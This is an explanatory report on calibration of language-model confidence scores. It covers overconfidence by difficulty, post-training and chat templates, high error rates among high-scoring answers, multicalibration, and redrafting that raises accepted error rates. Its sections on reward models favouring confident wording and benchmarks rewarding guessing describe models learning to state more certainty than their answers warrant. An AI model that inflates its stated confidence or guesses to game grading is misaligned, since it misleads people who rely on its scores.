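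The share of errors that were confident is still useful for estimating how many of a model's errors would escape review. In this test, 72 percent of the wrong answers had scores of 80 or more, so a threshold of 80 would have sent only 28 percent of the errors to a reviewer. To judge whether the scores are informative, we also need the same share for right answers, which was 97 percent. Wrong answers were therefore less likely than right ones to have a high score, although most of them did.

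The 72 percent figure also depends on how the answers are graded. When Sánchez had an automated system regrade them more generously, the share of errors with scores of 80 or more fell to about 50 percent. The accepted error rate would fall too. If regrading only turned wrong answers into right ones, at most 47 errors remained below 80, so about the same number would remain at 80 or more, which is roughly 7 percent of the 659 answers there. Sánchez treats the regrading as provisional, and when he reviewed 34 of its changes himself, he judged four too lenient. The true accepted error rate at 80 may therefore lie between 7 and 18 percent, which is above a 5 percent target.

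### Overconfidence grows with difficulty

A model's error rate at high confidence can change sharply from one set of questions to another, and difficulty explains part of this. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six question sets. Across answers at all confidence levels, the models reported 88 percent confidence on average and were right 79 percent of the time. The models, which include GPT-4o and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them as the companies' leading models.

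The 9-point gap combines overconfidence on some question sets with underconfidence on others. On science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, most models were right more than 90 percent of the time but reported lower confidence. On logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, GPT-4o reported 86 percent confidence on average and got 36 percent right. On the same puzzles, o3 reported 82 percent confidence and got 97 percent right.

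People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have documented it since the 1970s. The usual statistical explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when the questions get harder.

Different tests vary in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty changes. They give the model a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The questions range from easy, such as guessing within 20 years for a man who has already reached 80, to hard, such as guessing within one year from a person's sex alone.

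The correct probability comes from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration. For a guess of k years with a margin of r years, it is:

P(correct) = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

Here Sᵢ is the probability that the person survives to age i, given their sex and the age they have already reached, and qᵢ is the probability that someone of the same sex who reaches age i dies at that age. The researchers can therefore compare each confidence score with a known probability instead of estimating accuracy from a group of answers.

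For the one-year margin, the hardest version, the models reported 34.2 percent confidence on average, and the true probability was 9.6 percent. For the 20-year margin, the easiest version, they reported 80.5 percent, and the true probability was 92.0 percent. Confidence rose by 46 points between the two, while the true probability rose by 82.

The five reasoning models did much better on this test than the six ordinary chat models. Their calibration error averaged 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models, and the correlation between their scores and the true probabilities was 0.94, compared with 0.48. Michael and colleagues also measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means no rise and 1 means roughly that confidence does not change with difficulty. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from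 2024, scored 0.996.

Some of this advantage may come from memory, because the life tables are public. Another model flagged strong signs of specific values from the tables in about half of o3's answers and about 71 percent of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. But memory can't explain all of the advantage, because the two Claude Sonnet models were also well calibrated, and fewer than 1 percent of their answers showed such signs.

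Reasoning models were not reliably calibrated on the other question sets. On true-or-false trivia, the two groups had similar calibration errors, about 0.10 and 0.12. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average reported confidence was 99.4 percent, but 84.9 percent of its answers were correct. That average means at most 13 percent of its answers could have scored below 95, so most of its errors would probably have passed a 95 percent threshold.

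One question set resembles checking a draft against a source. Each model received a passage, a question and an answer, and the prompt presented the answer as the model's own. Of these answers, 52 percent were correct and the rest contained deliberate errors. OpenAI's o3 gave them an average confidence score of 54 percent, close to the share that were correct, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave them an average of 95.7 percent. Even if Claude had given every correct answer 100 percent, its scores for the wrong ones would have averaged 91 percent.

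The document audit has a more recent example of confidence scores that hardly change with question difficulty. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered every question that links two facts, but it got 7 of 21 wrong when the questions link five facts. It scored all of these answers at 90 or more.

The benchmark by ffrench-Constant and colleagues covers physical scenarios, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts a model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The models' Brier scores on the same questions ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and reported 25 percent confidence each time would score 0.1875. Five of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse.

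Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the worst score. Nearly all its confidence scores were close to 25 or between 80 and 100, and its accuracy hardly rose with its confidence. It was right on 55 percent of the questions overall, so its most confident answers can't have been right much more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best models, was underconfident in all four categories.

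Larger models and more reasoning seemed to help. Within each generation, the larger model had the lower Brier score. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 with little reasoning to 0.117 at its standard setting, but a higher setting did not improve it further (0.121).

### Newer models on other tasks

Some models from the second half of 2026 are much better calibrated, at least on certain tasks. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 198 portraits, shown one at a time. The models judged whether each portrait was a real photograph or AI-generated and gave a confidence score.

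Most of the 14 models that the team tested in June were overconfident. The worst was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with an average confidence of 87.5 percent and an accuracy of 58.3 percent. Four weeks later, the team tested five newly released models, and all five had average confidence within 6 percentage points of their accuracy. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right 92.8 percent of the time, the gap was 0.1 points. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points.

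These gaps are averages, which can hide overconfidence at the top of the scale. GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the largest gaps in the study, with an average score 8.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but its wrong answers still averaged about 85. The averages also don't show which portraits a model gets wrong. Claude Fable 5 recognised every AI-generated image but labelled 23 percent of the real photographs as AI-generated.

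Author identification provides stronger evidence of underconfidence. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2's reported confidence averaged 17 percent on recently published papers, stories, peer reviews and Reddit comments, but it was right 27 percent of the time. It gave a quarter of its answers a confidence of 25 percent or more, and 87 percent of those were right.

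This result goes against the hard-easy effect, because the model was underconfident even though the task is hard. Not every model was underconfident. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest average confidence in the study and performed very poorly on every type of text. For someone who uses a threshold, underconfidence also sends correct answers to a reviewer unnecessarily.

Claude Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with 80 percent confidence or more in 0.3 percent of all its answers, compared with 5.1 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Desai and colleagues conclude, partly from Fable's result, that confident answers are almost always right. But these percentages are shares of all answers, including the many with low scores, so they don't measure how often confident answers are wrong. Only a quarter of Fable's answers reached 25 percent confidence, so at most a quarter reached 80, and at least 1.2 percent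 of those were wrong. If only 5 percent of its answers reached 80, the error rate among them would be 6 percent.

A model that is well calibrated on one task can be overconfident on another. GPT-5.6 Sol was almost perfectly calibrated on portraits, but in the document audit, its answers in the top confidence range had an average score of 98 and were right only 81 to 83 percent of the time.

The gap was much larger on research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 percent chance of solving. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to solve them. The team removed 13 problems that had already been solved or had a faulty statement. For the remaining 87, the average stated probability was 61.7 percent,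 but the model solved only nine, or 10.3 percent. The team confirmed the solutions with Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, although some of the checks assumed certain geometric facts without proof.

| Stated probability | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

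The model's probabilities were far too high. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 of a constant 50 percent forecast. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 percent chance of success, compared with 5 of the other 70. The probabilities therefore still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71.

Only one problem had a stated probability of 90 percent or more, so the study can't give an error rate for the top of the scale. The model failed on that problem. It reduced the problem to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove, and Khaitan and colleagues report that it repeatedly mistook plausible reductions of this kind for full proofs.

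This study differs from releasing a scored draft in two ways. The model forecast its success before starting work, whereas a score for a finished draft can be based partly on the draft itself. The model also chose problems it thought it was likely to solve, which made it more likely to pick ones whose difficulty it had underestimated. It might have been less overconfident about problems someone else had chosen.

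## Why do models give high scores to wrong answers?

Models make some confident errors because the questions are hard (the hard-easy effect), but researchers have also traced such errors to how developers train and grade models. The evidence is strongest for post-training. A base model, which has only learned to predict the next token, usually has fairly well-calibrated token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. Post-training tends to improve the model's answers but worsen its calibration.

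### Post-training and the chat format

A chat assistant differs from its base model in that it has gone through post-training and that software puts each question into a chat template, a fixed format that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested these two differences separately. For two sizes each of the open models Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, they compared the base version, the post-trained version without the template and the post-trained version with it. The models answered MMLU questions, and the scores were the probabilities of the four answer letters.

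The table shows averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 68.1% | 0.062 |
| Post-trained, no template | 71.8% | 0.193 |
| Post-trained, with template | 72.9% | 0.220 |

Post-training raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 percentage points, and the template raised it by another 2.7. Accuracy also rose at both steps, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed that calibration had worsened.

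The effect varied widely between models. Post-training added 32 points for the smaller Gemma model but only 2 for the larger Llama model, where the template added 3. The template's effect also depends on the scoring method. With P(True), adding the template lowered the ECE in three of the six models.

Base models are well calibrated, but not in the percentages they write. When the researchers asked for a percentage for each of the four options, the base models had an average ECE of 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the post-trained models with the template. Three of every four options are wrong, so a model that writes high percentages for all of them has a very high ECE.

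The comparison can't show which part of post-training makes the scores less reliable, because developers combine several kinds of training and the researchers tested only the finished models. It also requires access to the model both before and after post-training, so it can only be done with open models.

### Higher scores for a model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models give an answer a higher score when it appears to be their own. They showed each model a question with one of the four options as the answer and asked for its confidence in that answer. They put the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message.

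Average confidence was higher for answers inserted in the assistant's message under all three scoring methods. The difference was 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases from "very low" to "very high". The models hadn't chosen these answers, because the researchers inserted all four options in turn, including the wrong ones. The percentage prompt also said "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may account for part of the gap.

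This result is the opposite of what we would expect from sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a reason to be confident in it.

Their remedy is to put the model's answer in the user's message before asking for a score. This requires no retraining and works with any model that returns text. When models gave their scores as percentages, it lowered the ECE by an average of 0.18 on MMLU, 0.15 on MMLU without answer options, 0.08 on school mathematics and 0.06 on common misconceptions. On GPT-5.2, it lowered average confidence by 11 points and the ECE by 0.09.

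A lot of overconfidence remains after this change. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100 percent. The average total was still 135 to 243 percent with the answers in the user's message, depending on the scoring method, compared with 198 to 315 percent in the assistant's message. The change also shifts scores across the whole scale, so a company that adopts it would have to remeasure the error rate for scores above 0.95. The researchers tested only questions with definite answers, and they leave open whether the bias affects longer text in the same way.

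### Rewards for confident wording

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in post-training. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they would prefer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its responses get higher rewards. If the reward model has a bias, the language model learns to produce responses that the bias favors.

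*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward models favoured responses with high confidence scores, regardless of how good the responses were. A language model can therefore earn more reward by writing "95" instead of "70" after the same answer. When the team changed the reward to counter this bias, calibration error fell, which supports their explanation. However, this explanation applies to verbalized confidence and doesn't by itself explain why token probabilities also become overconfident.

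Preference collapse may explain why models give high token probabilities to wrong answers. It occurs when training on human preferences shifts too much probability from the alternatives to the favoured response. Suppose a base model gives 25 N·m a probability of 0.7 and 30 N·m a probability of 0.3, and its first choice is right on 70 percent of such questions. If post-training raises the first probability to 0.98, the model gives the same answer and is still right on 70 percent of such questions, but the answer now passes a threshold of 0.95.

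*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports that this effect carries over to multiple-choice questions. The preference-trained models in the study had an ECE between 14 and 20 percent. Further training reduced it to between 2 and 7 percent, so the loss of calibration is at least partly reversible.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that developers' tests reward models for guessing. Their argument begins with base models, which they expect to make errors even if the training text contains none. They compare generating a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. To turn a model into a classifier, they count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. They then prove a lower bound on the model's errors:

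error rate ≥ 2m − v/e − δ

Here m is the share of statements the classifier gets wrong in a test set that is half valid statements and half random errors, v and e are the numbers of valid and wrong statements, and δ measures the model's miscalibration at the cut-off. For birthdays, v/e is tiny because each right date has 364 wrong alternatives. The training objective also keeps δ small, so a model that can't recognise the right birthday will often generate a wrong one.

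Models are especially likely to get a fact wrong if it appears only once in the training text, because they can't infer it from a pattern. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The torque value for an uncommon machine may be a similar kind of fact.

This part of the argument explains why models give wrong answers, but not why those answers get high scores. A well-calibrated model would give a guessed birthday a low probability.

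The second part of the argument concerns post-training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and declining earns zero, so guessing is never worse. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit. A developer who trains a model to do well on such tests therefore has a reason to train it to guess.

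They propose that test instructions specify a confidence target t, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and give zero points for "I don't know". Answering is then worthwhile only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t.

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for t = 0.75, but the formula gives 3.) At t = 0.95 it is 19 points, so a model that answers 100 questions and gets five wrong scores 95 − 5 × 19 = 0 points, the same as if it had declined every question.

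We can apply this rule to the document questions in Sánchez's audit. In the full collection, 478 of the answers with scores of 90 or more were right and 86 were wrong. With t = 0.9, those answers would earn 478 − 86 × 9 = −296 points, so the models would have done better by declining to answer.

The argument's main weakness is that it explains why a model decides to answer but not why it gives the answer a high score. A model could guess and still report 30 percent confidence, and that number would not affect its result on ordinary tests. Desai and colleagues observed something close to this in Claude Fable 5.2, which was underconfident when it identified who wrote a text. A model can therefore guess without being overconfident, although grading may still encourage answers that sound more certain than they should.

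Kalai and colleagues support their claim about grading with theory and the review of benchmarks, but they don't test whether the penalty would make models better calibrated. They acknowledge that their framework treats all errors as equally serious. It counts a long response with one false statement the same as one with many. Giving a model access to search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

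### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

Some confident errors can't be due to missing knowledge, because the model answers the same question correctly in another context. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) and *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) looked for such errors in open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

The HACK study asked each model a trivia question six times and kept the question only if all six answers were right. It then asked the question again after an introduction that shouldn't change the answer, such as a child asking for help with a school project. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

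The models now gave wrong answers to between 3 and 14 percent of the questions they had answered correctly six times, depending on the model, the introduction and the question set. To check whether a model still had the right information, the team shifted the model's activations towards the pattern typical of correct answers. This corrected 13 to 21 percent of these errors, compared with 5 to 7 percent of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly.

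The team measured certainty using the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. When the questions had everyday introductions, 9 to 43 percent of the errors counted as highly certain, depending on the model, question set and measure.

The researchers called an answer "highly certain" if its score was above the cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers. For one base model, Mistral 7B, that cut-off was a token probability of only 0.5, rather than 0.95, and about 20 percent of the model's errors were above it. In the post-trained version of Mistral, about 20 percent of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, which fits the other evidence that post-training inflates scores.

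The 9 to 43 percent is a share of errors, and these high-certainty errors are a much smaller share of all questions. For the base version of Mistral, about 5 percent of the answers on one question set were errors of this kind, and 18 percent of those had high certainty as measured by token probability. High-certainty errors were therefore roughly 1 percent of the questions the model could answer. On the other question set, they were just under 4 percent.

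These errors also tend to recur when the prompt is reworded. On the second question set, Mistral's highly certain errors under two different introductions overlapped by 41 percent on average, compared with 14 percent for randomly chosen errors. Rewording the prompt is therefore an unreliable way to find them. Checking with a different model may be more useful, because two models' errors overlapped very little on questions both could answer (0.09 to 0.16, where 1 is complete overlap).

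### Familiar associations that override a condition

Larger and newer models make related errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), each of 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two people, then adds a fact that rules one out. One description fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten until it adds that the person never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The researchers also asked about each fact separately, such as whether Einstein won the prize.

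GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 got between 2.5 and 37 percent of the questions wrong, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. In 36 to 80 percent of those errors, the model had correctly answered separate questions about the two facts involved. Knowing both facts still helped, since Claude with little reasoning got 19 percent of the questions wrong when it had both facts right and 40 percent when it did not.

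Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to how often associations appear in the training text. In their model, a common association, such as Einstein with famous discoveries in physics, can outweigh the condition in the question. But their proof assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the competing associations, which is close to assuming the result. They also tested whether models prefer the more famous scientist, and found fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous. They conclude that specific associations matter more than fame, but they couldn't examine the training data to confirm this.

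A second test used 500 everyday decisions in which the prompt stated the condition that decided the answer. In one, a mechanic needs to read a mower's serial plate and try a key in its fuel cap, and the model must choose whether to drive the mower to the repair bay or walk there without it. Error rates ranged from 3.6 percent for Gemini to 36.4 percent for DeepSeek. Maintenance procedures often contain similar conditions, as when a step applies to only one revision of a machine.

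When the researchers supplied profiles of both scientists, the errors almost disappeared, and six of the eight model settings made none. Source documents don't always help this much, since models in Sánchez's audit made confident errors even when they had only the relevant documents.

### Why repeated sampling misses shared errors

Asking a model the same question several times works well for scoring confidence when the model is guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, so each date would have had a low agreement score.

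An error that the model repeats doesn't show up as disagreement between samples. If the model gives the same wrong value with probability q each time, all K samples contain that value with probability q^K. Ten samples all repeat the error about 3 percent of the time if q = 0.7, but about 82 percent of the time if q = 0.98. When they do, the wrong answer gets an agreement score of 1. Preference collapse can therefore weaken this method too, because it raises q without making the answer more likely to be right. Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem, because they all come from the same model and prompt, so they aren't independent checks.

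The experiments are consistent with this. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tested several measures of certainty as filters for errors, and the one based on differences between samples let the most errors through. Hu and colleagues tested error detectors on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the scientist questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance, and another method that compares samples had 0.58. A program that checked each answer against the profiles of both scientists reached 0.99, but it had facts the other methods lacked.

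## If scores are calibrated on average, does a 95 percent threshold keep errors below 5 percent?

A 95 percent threshold keeps errors below 5 percent if the scores are calibrated at every value above it. A low expected calibration error (ECE) isn't enough, because ECE is an average and can hide errors among the highest scores or in one type of document. Even a calibrated score becomes unreliable if the system keeps redrafting a document until a draft passes.

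### Why calibrated scores limit the error rate

Suppose a system accepts every draft with a score of at least t. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, a fraction 1 − s of the drafts with score s is wrong. Averaging over all accepted drafts gives

accepted error rate = 1 − E[score | score ≥ t] ≤ 1 − t

Here E[score | score ≥ t] is the mean score of the accepted drafts. It can't be lower than t, because no accepted draft has a score below t. With a threshold of 0.95, the error rate is therefore at most 5 percent.

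The expected error rate is usually below 5 percent. If 300 accepted drafts score 0.95, 200 score 0.97 and 100 score 0.99, we expect 15 + 6 + 1 = 22 wrong drafts out of 600, or 3.7 percent. This is a long-run average, so a single batch can do worse. If all 600 drafts scored 0.95, we would expect 30 errors, and nearly half of such batches would have more than 30.

The 5 percent limit holds even without perfect calibration, as long as the accepted drafts, taken together, are right at least as often as their mean score indicates. Scores below the threshold can be badly calibrated because the system doesn't accept those drafts, and underconfidence above it means the error rate is lower than the scores imply.

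*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) proves that if accuracy changes continuously with the score, then scores are perfectly calibrated exactly when mean score and accuracy match above every possible threshold. Comparing the two above a threshold is also more reliable than comparing them at a single score, because it uses more graded drafts.

### A low ECE with many errors at the top

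Suppose 900 of 1,000 drafts have scores below 0.95 and are perfectly calibrated. The other 100 have a mean score of 0.97, all above the threshold, but only 80 of them are correct. The ECE is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × |0.80 − 0.97| = 0.017

This ECE is very low, yet 20 percent of the accepted drafts are wrong. The 17-percentage-point gap adds little to the average because only a tenth of the drafts are in the top bin.

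A low ECE limits miscalibration among the accepted drafts more tightly when coverage is higher. If a bin boundary is at the threshold, the gap between mean score and accuracy among accepted drafts is at most the ECE divided by the coverage. With an ECE of 0.017 and 10 percent coverage, the gap can be as large as 0.17, as in the example. With 90 percent coverage, it is at most 0.019. If the mean score were again 0.97, the error rate among accepted drafts would be at most 4.9 percent.

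Even when a threshold accepts every draft, a low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't guarantee an error rate below 5 percent. For example, a model that is right on 94 percent of drafts and gives every draft a score of 0.97 has an ECE of 0.03. A threshold of 0.95 accepts all of its drafts, and 6 percent of them are wrong.

### Groups with high error rates

Suppose a system accepts 1,000 documents, all with a score of 0.95. Of these, 900 are routine and 2 percent of them are wrong, while 100 are unusual and 32 percent of them are wrong. That makes 18 + 32 = 50 errors, or 5 percent, so the scores are calibrated overall and the error rate meets the target. But a technician who uses one of the unusual documents faces a 32 percent chance that it is wrong.

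A quality check could easily miss this. A random sample of 200 accepted documents would contain about ten errors, as expected, and reviewers would see the pattern only if they counted errors separately for the roughly 20 unusual documents in the sample. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of documents. If 20 percent were unusual, 8 percent of all accepted documents would be wrong.

Calibration can differ between languages. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that models trained mainly on English, such as Meta's Llama 3, are calibrated only in English. A company that measured calibration on its English manuals could therefore be wrong about its German ones. Calibration can also be poor on questions about cultural knowledge. In *MSQA* (2026), a test of culturally specific facts in several languages, most models were right on only 20 to 50 percent of the questions where their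 stated confidence was above 90 percent.

Other groups are harder to identify in advance. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method that finds them from graded answers. It learns which questions have similar calibration errors, then averages the difference between outcome and score over each question's neighbours. In tests of 12 models on four datasets, the calibration error in the worst region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error in 18 of the 48 combinations. In those 18, the worst region contained 41 percent of the test examples on average. However, the study used only base models, which have not gone through post-training, so the figures may differ for commercial assistants.

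### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it to make predictions about people fairer. In one of their examples, a lender gives everyone in a disadvantaged group the same low probability of repaying a loan. Even if that probability is right for the group as a whole, it is too low for the members who are likely to repay. Multicalibration therefore also covers smaller groups within larger ones:

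P(correct | score = s, group g) = s, for every score s and every group g in a chosen collection.

The limit derived above then holds within each group, so a threshold of 0.95 would keep the error rate at or below 5 percent for both routine and unusual documents.

If the groups don't overlap, a company can calibrate each one separately, as *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) points out. But the same procedure can be about hydraulic pumps, written in German and based on an outdated source. The usual algorithm for overlapping groups finds the group and score with the largest gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of outputs, and corrects that score. For example, if drafts about pumps with a score of 0.95 are right only 80 percent of the time, the algorithm lowers their score to 0.80. This may worsen the calibration of the German documents,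 so the algorithm repeats these steps until all the remaining gaps are small.

Detommaso and colleagues applied this method to language models. They point out that a model can be overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about US state capitals, yet perfectly calibrated on the two together. They grouped prompts by clustering similar ones or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it involves mathematics.

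The method was tested on P(True) scores, the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, from four small models. On the engineering questions in MMLU, it reduced the mean squared gap between score and accuracy from 0.133 to 0.052, or from a typical gap of 36 points to 23. On law questions, the typical gap fell from 36 points to 9. A simple correction that ignored the groups achieved most of this improvement, reducing the typical gap to about 24 points on engineering (a mean squared gap of 0.056) and 10 points on law.

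The choice of groups matters because a group that looks well calibrated can contain smaller groups that are not. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) first multicalibrated scores by topic for answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Computer-security answers with scores between 70 and 80 percent then looked well calibrated, with a mean score of 76.1 percent and an accuracy of 74.7 percent. But among these answers, accuracy was only 50.0 percent when the model had considered several plausible answers in its written reasoning and 90.6 percent when it had not, although both groups had almost the same mean score.

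Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on the model's reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. This lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0 percent on four question sets, compared with grouping by topic alone. The method needs access to the model's reasoning and a second model to label it.

Small groups are the main difficulty. In practice, researchers aim for approximate multicalibration. Detommaso and colleagues and Fedorova and colleagues use a definition that allows each group a mean squared gap of up to α divided by the group's share of all outputs, where α is a chosen tolerance. With α = 0.001, the typical gap can be about 4 points in a group with half of the outputs and 32 points in a group with 1 percent of them, so the guarantee is weakest for rare documents. The guarantee also averages over all scores in the group, so it has the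 same weakness as ECE at the top of the scale.

A smaller α requires more graded data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of examples needed. This bound grows only slowly with the number of groups, but it increases about 32-fold if the smallest group becomes ten times smaller. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), halving the error takes about four times as much data for ordinary calibration and about eight times as much for multicalibration, though multicalibration also takes only about four times as much if the number of groups is fixed.

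These results describe how data needs grow, but a company can estimate its own needs more directly. If an engineer grades 100 accepted documents from one group and finds five wrong, a 95 percent confidence interval for that group's error rate runs from roughly 2 to 11 percent. If the group makes up a tenth of the total, the engineer has to pick about 1,000 documents at random to get 100 from that group. Sampling each group separately avoids this, but only for groups someone has already identified.

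### Redrafting until a draft passes

When a draft gets a low score, a company may have the model write a new one instead of sending the draft to a reviewer. This increases coverage, but it can also increase the error rate among accepted drafts, even if the score was calibrated on first drafts.

Suppose 80 percent of documents are easy and 20 percent are hard. Drafts of easy documents are always right and pass the threshold with probability 0.6. Drafts of hard documents are always wrong and pass with probability 0.1. For 1,000 documents with one attempt each, the system accepts 480 right drafts and 20 wrong ones, so 4 percent of accepted drafts are wrong. If every passing draft had a score of 0.96, those scores would be perfectly calibrated.

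Now suppose the system makes up to K attempts and stops when a draft passes. A document fails every attempt with probability 0.4^K if it is easy and 0.9^K if it is hard, which gives

accepted error rate = 0.2 × (1 − 0.9^K) / [0.8 × (1 − 0.4^K) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.9^K)]

For 1,000 documents, the results are:

| Maximum attempts | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Coverage | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
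| 1 | 480 | 20 | 50% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 672 | 38 | 71% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 749 | 54 | 80% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 792 | 82 | 87% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 800 | 130 | 93% | 14.0% |
| Unlimited | 800 | 200 | 100% | 20.0% |

With two attempts, the error rate is already above 5 percent. The score works the same way on every draft, but most easy documents pass early, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones. Of the documents that pass on the tenth attempt, about 98 percent are wrong. Writing ten drafts at once and keeping the one with the highest score gives the same result as ten attempts, because either way a document is accepted if at least one draft passes.

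Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same effect in programming. They had models write up to 200 solutions to each problem and accepted the first one that passed standard tests. They then used more thorough tests to find which accepted solutions were wrong. The share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved easy problems early and were more likely to pass hard ones with faulty code. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

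They also describe the process with a mathematical model of easy and hard problems, in which solutions to either kind can be right or wrong. With their values for Llama 3.1 8B, the mathematical model gives an error rate among accepted solutions of about 16 percent after one attempt and 28 percent after ten.

These experiments used program tests rather than confidence scores, but the calculation applies to any check that sometimes accepts wrong outputs. The effect depends on scores varying between drafts. If a model writes the same wrong draft each time and gives it the same low score, redrafting won't get it accepted. To measure the effect, a company has to find the error rate for documents that have gone through the whole redrafting process, because the rate for first drafts can be much lower.

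### Serious and minor errors

The error rate among accepted documents counts a wrong torque value and a wrong cross-reference equally. Suppose two systems each release 1,000 documents, 50 of which contain one error. The first system's errors are 49 wrong cross-references and one wrong torque value, and the second system's are ten wrong cross-references and 40 wrong torque values. If a wrong cross-reference costs $10 in lost time and a wrong torque value costs $10,000 in damage, the first system's errors cost $10,490 and the second's cost $400,100. Both systems have an error rate of 5 percent, and both could have perfectly calibrated scores.

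A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily remove the serious errors. If a model gives low scores to cross-references and high scores to torque values, raising the threshold may remove most of the wrong cross-references and leave all the wrong torque values. The error rate would fall, but the errors that cause almost all of the damage would remain.

Stroebl and colleagues gave one point for a right solution and deducted up to eight for a wrong one. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even with no penalty for computation. In their mathematical model, with a ten-point penalty, almost all the models would have scored best by making no attempts. However, they applied the same penalty to every wrong solution, so their analysis doesn't separate serious errors from minor ones.

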